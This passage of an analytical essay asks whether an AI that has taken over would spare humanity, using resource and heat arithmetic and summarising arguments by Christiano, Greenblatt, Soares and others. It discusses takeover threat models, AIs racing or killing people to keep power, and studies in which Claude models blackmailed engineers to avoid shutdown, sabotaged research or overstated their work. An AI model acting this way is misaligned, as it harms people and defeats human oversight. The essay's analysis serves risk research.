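We can test these guesses against the rate at which galaxies are moving out of reach. The expansion of space is accelerating, so galaxies are continually passing the distance beyond which nothing leaving here could ever reach them. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that the region we could still affect shrinks by about one part in 5 billion a year. The proportion is much the same for any spacecraft travelling at 2% to 100% of the speed of light.

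The AI would therefore lose about one part in 60 billion, or 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, by delaying a month. This is within Christiano's range and well below Greenblatt's limit. It would lose a fifth of a billionth by delaying a year, and a full billionth by delaying five years. A delay of about 44 hours would use up Greenblatt's trillionth for uploads.

Stars also burn fuel while the AI waits. Each year the Sun uses roughly one part in 70 billion of the energy available from its hydrogen, so this increases the yearly loss by less than a tenth. An AI that never left the solar system would lose about one part in 60 billion of the Sun's remaining light by waiting a month, because the Sun has about five billion years left. This matches the figure from Ord only by coincidence.

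The loss is still large in absolute terms. Ord estimates that about three galaxies pass out of reach every year, so an AI that delayed by a month would lose roughly a quarter of a galaxy. By his figures, that is equivalent in power to more than a billion Suns. An AI that valued all resources equally would care far more about avoiding the delay than about anything in the solar system, including Earth. It would have a strong reason to launch its first probes before turning to Earth's rock or sunlight.

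Ord sees little reason to rush. He argues that a year's delay would be worthwhile if it made spacecraft faster by even one part in 5 billion, or raised the chance of success by as much. He relies on the standard model of cosmology, in which the universe's expansion keeps accelerating, and acknowledges that some evidence casts doubt on it. If the expansion doesn't keep accelerating, the loss from a delay might be even smaller.

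The estimates are much less secure if the AI is impatient. Greenblatt makes an exception for an AI that would lose much more than one part in a million from a month's delay. This exception covers even fairly patient AIs, because a discount rate of about 0.001% a year already produces a loss of one part in a million. An AI that discounted the future at 1% a year, as a patient human investor might, would lose about one part in 1,200 by waiting a month, which is 50 million times the loss from the expansion of the universe. It would also care less about distant galaxies, but it would still lose far more by waiting a month than by leaving Earth its sunlight.

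Competition could make an AI lose even more by delaying. Christiano and Greenblatt both warn that several AIs might race each other to expand. Suppose two start with equal industries that double every month, and one waits a month to protect Earth's climate. Its rival would then be twice as large. If they ended up dividing everything in proportion to their size, the one that waited would get a third instead of half. If both waited, they would lose almost nothing between them, but they would need a way to ensure that neither cheated.

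### The cost by design and by total

The last column of the table uses Ord's figures for the reachable universe: about 20 billion galaxies, 10²¹ to 10²³ stars in total, and a total power of about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts. The figures for matter assume 10²¹ stars, so they are upper limits. The estimates from Christiano and Greenblatt cover all the costs, including delay.

| What the AI gives up | Share of a solar system total | Share of the reachable universe |
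|---|---|---|
| The sunlight that Earth intercepts | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output | 4 × 10⁻³⁰ |
| An opening at 0.3 AU with no collectors behind it | 3 × 10⁻⁵ of the Sun's output | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| An empty band at 0.3 AU with no collectors behind it | 1.1% of the Sun's output | 10⁻²² |
| The rest of Peters's sphere at 2.13 AU | 14% of the Sun's output, or 78% of the sphere's power | 10⁻²¹ |
| Earth's matter | 3 × 10⁻⁶ of all mass, or about half of the rocky planets and Moon | 6 × 10⁻²⁷ |
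| The Sun's matter, if it stays intact | 99.85% of all mass | 2 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Fuel to light Earth for five billion years without the Sun | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's mass | 4 × 10⁻³² |
| Light to grow food for everyone in shelters | 2 × 10⁻¹³ of the Sun's output | 2 × 10⁻³³ |
| A month's delay | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ of the Sun's remaining light | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Christiano's estimate for sparing people | – | 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁹ |
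| Greenblatt's estimate for preserving Earth | – | Under 10⁻⁹ |
| Greenblatt's estimate for uploads | – | About 10⁻¹² |

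## Does the arithmetic hold while an AI is still confined to Earth?

The tiny shares of matter and sunlight apply to an AI that can reach the whole solar system. An AI that had just taken control of today's industry would depend almost entirely on Earth's matter, fuels and sunlight. Human bodies would still make up only about one part in 15 trillion of Earth's matter, so being confined to Earth would give the AI no more reason to want our atoms, though it would give it much more reason to want our land, power stations and factories.

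### What an Earthbound AI could use

People have put very little into space so far. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, has launched about 7,400 tonnes into orbit since 2023, more than 80% of the world's total each year, according to its prospectus (Fortune, 2026). The world's steelworks produce that much steel in about two minutes. If everything SpaceX launched had been solar collectors that weighed one kilogram per square metre and were 20% efficient, they would supply about two gigawatts, or one ten-thousandth of civilisation's power use.

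On Earth, an AI with a growing industry would soon run short of the fuels people use now. If energy use started at 20 terawatts and doubled every year, recoverable fossil fuels would last about five and a half years, and recoverable nuclear fuels about nine. Fusion reactors could run for far longer on deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater. The sea holds enough deuterium to produce energy at the rate Earth absorbs sunlight for about four million years.

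An AI without fusion would probably turn to solar panels, which take up land. Covering all of Earth's land with 20%-efficient panels would yield about 5,600 terawatts, so an AI starting from 20 terawatts could double its power about eight times before it ran out of land. After five doublings, the panels would cover about as much land as the world's crops do now. The AI could start with deserts, but if it were indifferent to humans, it would have no reason to build only there.

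### How fast automated industry could grow

If machines could do all factory work, including building more machines, industry could grow much faster than it does now. Researchers call this an industrial explosion. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates its speed from US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. He calculates how fast the whole system could expand if it made its own robot workers and invested all its output in further growth.

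Binder finds that output would double about once a year, even with no new technology. If the machines invested only half of what they produced, doubling would take 20 months, and if they burned no fossil fuels, it would take closer to two years. Minerals would not slow growth much, because mining is only about 1% of output and even a large rise in its price would make little difference.

The start would be slower, because today's factories make many consumer goods and very few robots. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double the first time and another two to double again. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's interview with him, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that his work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems fair, since the tables can't be used to predict whether anyone will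 build machines that do all the work.

Better technology could make growth faster still. Tom Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times of a week in *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a podcast from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They imagine AIs first directing human workers, then running factories that copy themselves, and finally making things atom by atom.

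### How hot Earth would get

Nearly all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, and Earth can get rid of it only by radiating it into space. Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, work out how much this would warm the planet. A surface radiates in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero, so

warming = T × ((1 + x)^¼ − 1)

Here T is Earth's present average temperature, 288 kelvin or about 15 °C, and x is industry's waste heat divided by the sunlight Earth absorbs. Earth absorbs about 122,000 terawatts, so today's 20 terawatts of waste heat warm the planet by about a hundredth of a degree. The greenhouse gases people have emitted trap nearly 70 times as much heat as industry releases directly.

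| Waste heat as a share of absorbed sunlight | Power (terawatts) | Doublings from 20 terawatts | Average warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,220 | 5.9 | 0.7 °C |
| 9% | 10,500 | 9.0 | 6 °C |
| 18% | 21,600 | 10.1 | 12 °C |
| 72% | 88,000 | 12.1 | 42 °C |
| 100% | 122,000 | 12.6 | 54 °C |

Balbi and Lingam cite models in which a rapid rise of about 6 °C is enough to make ecosystems collapse worldwide. At 12 °C, large areas could become too hot for people and most other mammals to survive. At around 42 °C, so much water vapour could rise into the upper atmosphere that Earth would gradually lose its oceans.

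The formula assumes that all the energy becomes heat, that Earth keeps reflecting 30% of sunlight, that the atmosphere doesn't change and that temperatures have time to settle. It probably underestimates the warming. When Balbi and Lingam applied it to a forecast of industrial heat in the United States and western Europe, it gave 0.36 °C, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C. The oceans would delay the warming only slightly at the highest powers in the table, because waste heat equal to the sunlight Earth absorbs could warm the top 100 metres of the sea by a degree in about two weeks.

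Solar panels on the ground add less heat because they mostly use sunlight that Earth would have absorbed anyway. They warm the planet only by reflecting less than the land or sea beneath them. Covering all of Earth in perfectly black panels would still warm it by about 27 °C. If an AI's machines gave off a tenth as much waste heat, it would reach the same temperature only 3.3 doublings later.

At last year's 1.7% growth in energy use, people would take about 400 years to heat Earth by 12 °C in this way. An industry that already used as much energy as civilisation does now would take ten years if it doubled every year, or ten weeks if it doubled every week.

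Computers and factories can work at temperatures too hot for people. An indifferent AI would therefore have little reason to stop at ten doublings, and might continue until cooling its machines became harder than putting new ones in space. An AI that wanted to keep Earth habitable could stop after about six doublings and continue growing elsewhere. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt expects that if AIs had all the power and no motive to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of this kind of growth.

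### Why companies already want to leave

Some companies now give similar reasons for putting data centres in orbit. Musk signed a 2026 memo, quoted in Scientific American, arguing that Earth can't meet AI's demand for electricity without hardship for communities and the environment. He also talks of harnessing "a non-trivial percentage" of the Sun's power, according to Manufacturing Digital's *Manufacturing on the Moon*. Even a millionth of the Sun's output is about 2,200 times the sunlight that Earth intercepts, so nobody could collect that much on Earth.

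Musk wants factories on the Moon to build AI satellites and launch them with an electromagnetic track. He suggests they could add 500 to 1,000 terawatts of satellites a year, or 25 to 50 times the power civilisation uses. Even at 1,000 terawatts a year, the satellites would take 380,000 years to reach a millionth of the Sun's output unless the factories also multiplied.

Musk sees Earth's small share of the Sun's light as a reason to expand into space. Others see it as a reason to expect that Earth will be safe from AI. But a company or an AI with an excellent reason to build in space can still keep building on Earth, just as people who buy a second house usually keep the first.

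Current plans are much smaller. SpaceX hopes to launch its first AI satellites as early as 2028, and Google plans to launch two test satellites by early 2027, according to The Next Web. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) finds that the main argument for such projects is cheaper energy, because sunlight is stronger and steadier in the right orbits than on the ground.

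Cooling is difficult in space too. Axios' *How data centers in space could become a reality* (2026) explains that there is no air to carry heat away from the computers, so they need huge radiators. But an AI could keep adding radiators in space, whereas Earth's surface area is fixed.

### Taking Mercury apart

In *Eternity in six hours* (2013), Armstrong and Sandberg set out the best-known plan for building a Dyson swarm. They would make it from Mercury, which is about 70% metal and 30% silicate rock and is close to where they want the collectors. Sunlight is nearly seven times as strong at Mercury as at the Moon, though the Moon is nearer to us and has weaker gravity.

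The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury, which would supply about three gigawatts. Machines use a tenth of this power to launch material into space, and the rest is used to process the material or is lost. They turn half of the material into collectors, which beam energy back to Mercury so the machines can dig faster. Armstrong and Sandberg allow five years for each load to become working collectors, and assume that a third of the sunlight that hits them becomes usable energy.

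They calculate that this would use up all of Mercury in 31 years, with most of its mass leaving in the last four. People on Earth would probably notice hardly any change in sunlight during that time. If a tenth of the energy goes into lifting material, the machines need 1.8 × 10³¹ joules in total, which over the last four years averages only about a thousandth of the finished swarm's power output. Most of the collectors would still be in preparation when the last rock left Mercury, and those already in place would probably block no more than about 1% of sunlight. The rest would move into position over the next five years, and Earth would go dark unless the AI left an opening.

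*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog post by thequantummilkman, argues that heat also limits how fast Mercury can be dismantled. Rock melts at about 2,000 kelvin, and even the most heat-resistant materials melt at about 4,000. If digging released as much heat as the energy used to lift the material, dismantling Mercury would take about 840 years with the surface at 2,000 kelvin and about 50 years at 4,000. The post also suggests using lighter collectors, which at one kilogram per square metre would need only about 13% of Mercury's mass. The AI could dig that out in roughly 10 to 170 years at the same temperatures.

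Even with these delays, an AI would want to take Mercury apart long before Earth. Pulling Mercury apart takes as much energy as the Sun emits in about 80 minutes. Earth takes about 140 times as much, equal to the Sun's whole output for seven and a half days or the sunlight that Earth intercepts in 45 million years. Fusing all the deuterium in the sea would supply only about 6% of the energy needed to dismantle Earth. An AI still confined to Earth could therefore strip the surface but would have great trouble taking the whole planet apart.

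Taking Earth apart would require as much energy as the Sun puts out in a week, but the work could take far longer. An AI that kept Earth's surface at 2,000 kelvin would need about 17,000 years, by thequantummilkman's method. People would die from the heat or the loss of sunlight long before the AI had used more than a little of Earth's matter.

An AI could send that first square kilometre of panels to Mercury without expanding industry on Earth. But with more factories here, it could send more machines and finish sooner, so an AI in a hurry would probably build in both places.

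### What people would delay in the early years

The resources people use would be a large share of what an AI had at first. Binder says that people now consume about four-fifths of what they produce. Suppose an AI took over the world's industry but let people go on consuming the same amount, and invested the rest. If people's share of the industry at the start is f, the AI will eventually fall behind an AI that gives them nothing by

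log₂(1 ÷ (1 − f)) doublings

When f is four-fifths, this comes to 2.3 doublings. The AI gives up 80% of its output in the first year, but that share soon becomes very small because people's consumption stays the same while industry grows. If industry doubles every year, the AI is delayed by 2.3 years. That delay loses it about half a billionth of everything it could reach, by Ord's figures for the expansion of the universe. The real delay might be shorter, since a factory that makes clothes or breakfast cereal can't easily switch to making robots.

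A patient AI with no rivals could therefore support people through the early years and give up almost nothing in the long run. The delay from supporting them would be much more serious for an AI that needed to grow quickly to survive.

### Contests between AIs

If several AIs were competing for power, each might be afraid to slow down for people's sake. An AI that let people keep four-fifths of its output would end up a fifth of the size of a rival that started at the same size and gave them nothing. If the two then divided everything in proportion to their size, it would get a sixth instead of half.

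Christiano thinks a contest like this is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. He points out that growing a couple of days faster gains the AIs almost nothing as a group, but can give one of them a much larger share. They might seize resources from people or ruin the climate to win a war, even if none of them valued those resources much in the long run. He considers this more likely than the case in Yudkowsky's sentence, where an AI that doesn't care about people at all kills them for resources.

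A two-day lead would matter only if industry grew very fast. If industry doubled every week, an AI with that lead would be 22% larger than its rival. If it doubled every year, the difference would be 0.4%, and the AIs would have more to gain by agreeing to protect Earth.

Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks one AI would quickly gain a decisive advantage. Very fast growth supports his view if one AI starts with a clear lead. If industry doubled every week, an AI with a three-month lead would have about 8,000 times as much of it as its rival and would win almost at once. With yearly doubling, it would have only 19% more. People would be in most danger if the race were close and growth were so fast that a few days could decide the winner.

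An agreement to slow down together would avoid this, but Greenblatt points out that some AIs wanting slow growth might not be enough. If even a few wanted to expand quickly, they would do so unless the others persuaded or stopped them. Binder expects the same problem between countries. If one country banned automated factories, the factories would move to another that allowed them, and a country with a two-year head start would have four times the production.

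### People as a threat

Soares suggests that an AI might also kill people to stop them from building a rival superintelligence. He expects that people would try to evade any surveillance by the AI, and asks why it would leave clever opponents behind it.

Carl Shulman, who researches the effects of advanced AI, replied that an AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person. He thinks this would take little energy compared with what human bodies use, and far less than a trillionth of the AI's resources. The guards would be copies of the AIs and robots that the AI already had everywhere else.

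Shulman's figure of a trillionth assumes an AI that already has most of the solar system. If guarding each person took 100 watts, about what a human body uses, guarding everyone would take 0.8 terawatts. This is 4% of the energy civilisation uses today, but would be only 0.004% if that energy use doubled ten times. Guarding everyone with present hardware might take much more, because a high-end AI chip uses about a kilowatt, and running one for each person would take about 40% of the world's energy.

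But an AI might not have to watch everyone. People would need a very large number of advanced chips to build a superintelligence, and only a few factories can make them. The AI could take over those factories and the large data centres, and leave everyone else alone. Soares could answer that people might manage with older chips or rebuild the factories in secret. Even so, checking for hidden factories is a much smaller job than watching eight billion people.

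A weak AI is more likely to find killing people worthwhile. Christiano suggests it might threaten people to make them give in, and carry out those threats. Greenblatt thinks some AIs might try to take over and fail, killing many people in the attempt. An AI that took over without gaining complete control might still kill most people to secure its power. None of these motives depends on how much matter or energy people contain.

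A weak AI would also have more use for people. It would have few robots at first, and Binder thinks factories might hire more people while the robots were being built. Greenblatt adds that an AI might want human allies for a time, and killing people would make allies harder to keep. The AI would therefore have a practical reason to keep many people alive while they had the best chance of stopping it, but that reason would disappear once robots could build more robots without them.

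## If sparing Earth is cheap, would a slight concern for people be enough?

Once an AI had secured its position, it would probably lose less than a billionth of what it could reach by sparing people. An indifferent AI would still have no reason to accept that loss, but one that cared even slightly about people might. The size of the solar system therefore improves people's chances if the AI gives some weight to what happens to them. Predicting whether it would, and whether people would like what it did as a result, requires arguments about AI minds, which are much less exact than the arithmetic.

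### A trillionth of the world's income

Christiano made this argument in his 2023 reply to Soares. He pointed out that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and that people spend far more than that on many minor causes, such as protecting the environment, treating fictional characters well and respecting gods that hardly anyone now believes in. If killing people would increase an AI's resources by only a billionth to a trillionth, he argued, then even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more to it than the extra resources.

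The $100 is about right, since the world economy produces a little over $100 trillion a year. On the same scale, the sunlight Earth intercepts would correspond to about $50,000 a year, and Earth's share of the solar system's matter about $300 million.

Among eight billion people, though, there will be somebody willing to give $100 to almost any given cause. Christiano's comparison therefore fits a large population of AIs better than a single AI with one set of goals. For one person, a trillionth of an eighty-year life is 2.5 thousandths of a second. Someone who takes a second to step round a snail spends 400 times that long on it, but many people don't look where they step.

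Shulman agreed with nearly all of Christiano's reply. He added that most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so telling them they will almost certainly die would be misleading if that isn't true. Soares answered that his post was only about an utterly indifferent AI, and he added a line at the top to make this clear. He thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something rather like people, but he doesn't expect people to survive as a result.

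### Why an AI might care slightly

Christiano's main reason for thinking an AI might care a little about people is that preferences form in messy ways. The AI would have dealt with people from the start and would owe its existence to them, and he sees many ways it could come to care a little about them, for better or worse. He could accept odds as low as 50% that an AI would care a little, but not 10%.

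MacAskill's 2026 version lists more motives. AIs might keep some people alive out of concern or nostalgia, to honour promises made to win human allies, or to experiment on humans. He argues that only a tiny fraction of AIs would need to care, and only by a tiny amount.

Several of these motives would lead an AI to spare very few people. An AI that wanted experimental subjects might need only a few thousand, and they might suffer. A promise to human allies would protect only those allies. MacAskill says "some humans", so his argument is about the survival of the species, and it could hold even if most people alive today died.

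If only a few AIs among many cared about people, they could perhaps build shelters, but the others might still overheat Earth.

Christiano and Greenblatt also think an AI might spare people to trade, either with aliens it meets later or with distant or hypothetical beings, such as ones that might be simulating it. Soares finds most of this implausible, and says that an AI that wanted to trade with aliens could kill people and keep scans of their brains to sell.

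### Why people and not something else?

Yudkowsky argues that if the billionaire gave $77 gifts to random causes, the money would probably never reach you. The same objection applies to slight concern, because an AI could care slightly about countless things. Soares asks why anyone paying an AI to preserve something would choose us instead of giant gold obelisks.

If an AI's minor concerns were chosen at random from everything possible, this objection would be decisive. An AI that gave a trillionth of its resources to each cause could support only a trillion causes, and far more than that are possible. But today's AI systems learn from an enormous amount of human writing and then spend their time working for people. An AI formed this way would probably count us among the trillion things it cared about most, which is all we would need to receive a trillionth.

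People also differ from gold obelisks in that they already exist. One reader of Yudkowsky's thread pointed out that an AI that takes over can't avoid deciding what happens to humanity, but it may never consider an obelisk that nobody has built. Another reader thought our role in creating AI was enough to make us special.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen answered this kind of argument with an imaginary speech by a future model, GPT-100. When people ask it to spare Earth, it replies that they are only one of its many predecessors. If it gave them an Earth, all the GPT-99s would want one too, and then the GPT-98s. It asks why people have a better claim than later models when they "didn't even manage to cure cancer." It says it might keep some simulated humans for research, living in a simulated 1999, because they would need far fewer resources than real ones.

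The speech is a good answer to anyone who thinks our role in history gives us a unique claim on an AI's gratitude, but it is weaker as an argument about resources. A million predecessors could each have as much sunlight as Earth receives and together use only about 0.05% of the Sun's output. They couldn't each have an Earth-mass planet, because the whole solar system has only about 333,000 Earth masses. But an old AI model wouldn't need a planet, since a copy of it would fit on a few storage drives, and the new AI could run it occasionally.

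GPT-100 also accuses people of hypocrisy for not preserving the Neanderthals and for driving many other species extinct. This charge is harder to answer, because it suggests that minds capable of caring about weaker creatures often don't, even when it would take little effort.

### Does caring slightly mean giving up a slight share?

A commenter on Greenblatt's 2025 notes objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of your resources. If you value a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents, you buy only peaches unless you want variety, rather than spending 1% of your fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI could prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them, but still give up the people for an extra galaxy.

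We can put this more precisely. Let V be the value an AI could get from all its resources if it ignored people, H the value it places on their survival, and c the fraction of its resources that it gives up by sparing them. If value rises in proportion to resources, the AI spares people only when

H > c × V

Christiano's argument works if the value the AI places on human survival (H) is a share of the value of everything it could ever do (V). An AI that set that share at a millionth would give up a billionth of V to spare us, however many resources it had. But if H is a fixed amount, having more resources doesn't make the AI more willing to spare Earth. Earth intercepts 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, and an AI that valued people less than that much light would take the light, however much other energy it had.

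Abundance increases the losses from delay, because the larger the reachable universe is, the more galaxies move out of reach every month. One reader on Redwood Research's site imagined an AI that valued killing one person at −1 and whatever it could do with one star at +1,000. Killing everyone would then be as bad as losing eight million stars. The reader thought that such an AI would slow down its industry to save people, but by Ord's figures for the expansion of the universe, it would wait only about three hours, since a month's delay loses the equivalent of more than a billion Suns in power.

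The result is different if each extra unit of resources is worth less to the AI than the one before. If value grows with the natural logarithm of resources, giving up a small fraction c of them lowers total value by about c, regardless of how much the AI has, so a fixed H larger than c is enough. The dispute therefore depends partly on whether an AI would value each additional galaxy less as it acquired more of them.

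Greenblatt replied that he isn't assuming this. By slight concern he means being willing to spend a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources on something, even after learning that one is extremely rich. He accepts that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of all matter would not keep people alive. But he says people don't usually think like that, and even fairly committed utilitarians probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to get another galaxy. The commenter answered that this describes people well but doesn't fit typical agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards an AI for successful behaviour.

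Arithmetic can't settle which kind of concern an AI would have, and nobody knows how to predict it from an AI's training either.

In his notes, Greenblatt allows that even an AI with the right kind of concern for people might never get round to keeping them alive. He observes that people and organisations are very bad at pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to their other work, because just organising the work takes more effort than the priority seems to deserve. An AI running a vast industry might be better at this, and he thinks such neglect is unlikely.

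Giving people a trillionth of its output would put an AI at a negligible disadvantage against AIs that gave nothing. If AIs build new AIs, the ones that give nothing might multiply faster, and competition could gradually eliminate slight concern for people. But after a hundred doublings, a line of AIs that always gave up a trillionth of its growth would be less than one part in ten billion smaller than a line that gave up nothing. The disadvantage would be much greater in the early years, when sparing people could mean delaying growth during a contest.

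### Something that only resembles people

Soares expects slight concern to go wrong in another way. If people took full control of nature, he says, they might end the suffering of wild animals or change the landscape to suit their taste. An AI that cared slightly about humanity might likewise replace us with an improved version, which Soares counts as killing us.

The objection is strongest if the AI cares about some feature of people. Suppose it learned to value grateful users. Real people are grateful only occasionally, so it could get more gratitude from simple simulations that thanked it all day. Abundant resources wouldn't protect us from this, because the AI would prefer the simulations even if it had no need to save energy.

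Greenblatt thinks an AI could instead respect what existing people want. He expects that many humans who met aliens on another planet wouldn't kill them or do anything as bad to them, even if the humans could use the planet's matter for computers. He thinks an AI could pick up a weak form of the same attitude even if its developers trained it only as carefully as their business required.

His critics reply that humans are a single example, and that respect for the wishes of weaker beings is a very specific thing for an AI to learn. They add that if developers could reliably produce it, most of the alignment problem would be solved. This is a fair objection to relying on such respect, but it doesn't show that a weak form of it is improbable. Developers could fail to make an AI put people first and still leave it slightly reluctant to kill them.

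Even a respectful AI might present people with an unpleasant choice. One commenter imagined it offering them either a bare shelter or a far more comfortable life as software. Many would eventually choose life as software, but it is hard to say whether their consent would be free. Greenblatt doesn't count uploading as death if the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection, so people who do count uploading as death in those cases would estimate more deaths from the same events.

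### Slight cruelty

An AI that could protect people with a tiny share of its resources could also be cruel to them with a tiny share. The cryptographer Wei Dai asked why an AI that devoted a trillionth of its resources to protecting weaker beings might not devote another trillionth to watching its enemies suffer, or to exercising arbitrary power. Humans have both of these desires. Dai said that, from a selfish point of view, he might prefer an AI that killed everyone to one that acted on all these desires, kind and cruel.

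Christiano replied that he had never ruled out spite, and that his 50% estimate of the chance of death includes cases where AIs have preferences about people that are incompatible with people's survival. But he thinks spite is much less likely in AIs than in humans, because it wouldn't benefit an AI during training. Any threats it learned to make would probably be a means to something else. Dai suggested that AIs could still learn spite by competing with each other in training, or from a developer's attempt to teach them justice.

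Christiano's point about training seems right, though the human writing that models learn from also contains plenty of spite. Dai also worried about how people would interpret a 50% chance of survival. Someone who heard that an AI might be slightly kind could imagine that half of all takeovers lead to a small utopia, which Christiano was not predicting.

### Horses and nature reserves

People's treatment of less powerful creatures supports both sides. In the United States, the number of horses and mules fell from about 25 million around 1920 to about three million by 1960, as tractors and cars replaced them. It has roughly doubled since then, mainly because people enjoy riding. Affection was enough to save the species but not to maintain most of its former population, and the remaining horses live where their owners want them.

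Protected land is a more hopeful precedent. Governments protect about a sixth of the world's land in some way, while Earth makes up only 0.22% of the planets' mass. An AI that protected a similar share of that mass could easily spare Earth. But governments have tended to choose land that is too cold, dry or steep to be worth much for farming, and have sometimes evicted the people who lived there.

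A slight concern for animals is not enough to protect them when it conflicts with a stronger preference about the same animals, as happens with farm animals. People give far more than a millionth of their income to animal welfare, but they spend much more on meat, eggs and cheese.

### Evidence from current AI models

A slight concern for people would have to carry over from training to unfamiliar situations to be enough. Researchers can test whether the concern or restraint that a model learns does this, though they can't test how an AI would behave with a solar system at its disposal.

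What models learn gives some reason for optimism. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* describes researchers who have become less worried, partly because language models gain a good understanding of human values from human text. One of them, David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. However, a model could understand human values without sharing them.

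In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how to correct misbehaviour in Claude, the AI model made by their employer, Anthropic. In fictional tests, earlier versions had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged other people's research. Training a model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI resisted temptation reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, the rate fell to about 3%. But training on scenarios so close to the tests did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits.

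Training on examples that looked quite different from the tests worked better. In these examples, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice. This training used about a twenty-eighth as much text as the largest set of imitation tests but reduced misbehaviour about as far, to roughly 1%, and the model also did better in a broader assessment. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs, combined with documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

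So some trained restraint carries over to new situations, but how well depends on the training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios resembling the tests, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues also found that an earlier model behaved worse when the AI in the test scenario had a name other than Claude. They think the model treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as fictional AIs often do. This is discouraging for anyone relying on slight concern, because a model's good behaviour may be partly a role it could stop playing.

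Other researchers have had less success. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs before the stage that teaches it to reason through problems. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in similar situations, but the effect mostly disappeared after the reasoning stage. In more realistic tests, the kind of document used made little difference.

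Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* adds evidence from everyday tasks. It describes models that play down problems in their work and sometimes persuade reviewers that they have accomplished things they haven't. This looks more like a desire to appear successful than a desire to help. It is the sort of near miss Soares has in mind when he predicts a replacement for humanity.

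Soares argues in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025) that a model's usual helpfulness is little evidence for or against its caring about people. A model that cared about people would be helpful, but so would one that cared about something else that happened to coincide with helping them during training. He compares this with humans' taste for sugar and fat, which led them to eat well until they invented fast food. He finds odd cases more informative, such as chatbots that encourage a user's delusions even though, when asked, they say the right thing to do is tell the person to get some sleep.

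His comparison also gives some reason for hope, because most people still want children, as evolution favoured, even though many now use contraception. They spend far more than a trillionth of their resources on raising them. If training left an AI with as much concern for humans as evolution left us for reproduction, that could be more than enough for it to spare Earth. But our evolved tastes also lead us to eat fast food, and nobody can say in advance which of an AI's habits would still serve the original aim of its training and which would not.

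### How likely people are to survive

Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research contain the most detailed estimate. He assumes that misaligned AIs have taken effectively all power, and guesses that, on average, about half of all people would then die, with a 25% chance of extinction within 300 years. He counts drastic changes to a person's mind as death if the person didn't consent.

He starts with industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that such a motive would not be enough, for example because the AIs were impatient or locked in a race. Multiplying 85% by 80% gives 68%, which he rounds to 70%. He also gives a 30% chance that the motive would be much stronger, enough for the AIs to devote more than a thousandth of their resources to it, and some chance that AIs wouldn't want to expand quickly. These raise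 the chance that most people survive the expansion to about 75%. He then adds other causes of death.

| Cause of death | Effect on people | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a high proportion die | 15% |
| A motive to kill or alter people | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | About 25% die on average | 5% |

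Together these give roughly a 25% chance of extinction. In the remaining 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. That adds 26 percentage points, so the average share of people killed across all cases is about half.

Greenblatt's conclusion depends mainly on the 85% figure, but he explains it less than his other figures. He calls his notes low-effort and says he ran out of time to discuss his reasons for it. In later comments, he said that trade contributed more to the figure than kindness did, and he put the chance that an AI would be slightly kind in the necessary way at roughly 50%. Anyone who rejects the arguments from trade should therefore use 50% instead of 85%. If the rest of his reasoning is unchanged, this lowers the chance that a motive exists and is enough from about 72% to 43%.

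John Clark Levin, who published his own estimate in 2026, thinks a takeover would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. He argues that people would fight back if the oceans were about to boil, so an AI would either lose early or have a reason to eliminate them. He also points out that hospitals and armies limit deaths until they collapse, after which deaths can rise suddenly. To kill about half of humanity, an AI would need an unusual combination of power and restraint. He compares this pattern with fatal airliner accidents, about half of which kill everyone on board and few of which kill an intermediate proportion.

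The comparison with airliners is weak, because nobody steers a crash toward a chosen number of deaths, but an AI could decide whom to spare. His point about resistance is better, because Greenblatt's scenario, in which an AI kills billions by accident and then carefully shelters the rest, requires people to stay fairly passive while it happens.

Levin gives a 29% chance that humanity goes extinct or survives only as a tiny remnant living as if in a zoo, an 8% chance that AI kills between 1% and 99% of people, and a 63% chance that it kills fewer than 1%. These figures include futures without a takeover. Given a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die. We get the same number if we treat the 29% and the 8% as the takeovers and assume that half of humanity dies in the middle group. If a tenth of the 63% were also takeovers, but with almost no deaths, the figure would drop to about 76%.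 His estimate is therefore sensitive to how often an AI could take over without killing many people, and slight concern for people might make such takeovers more likely.

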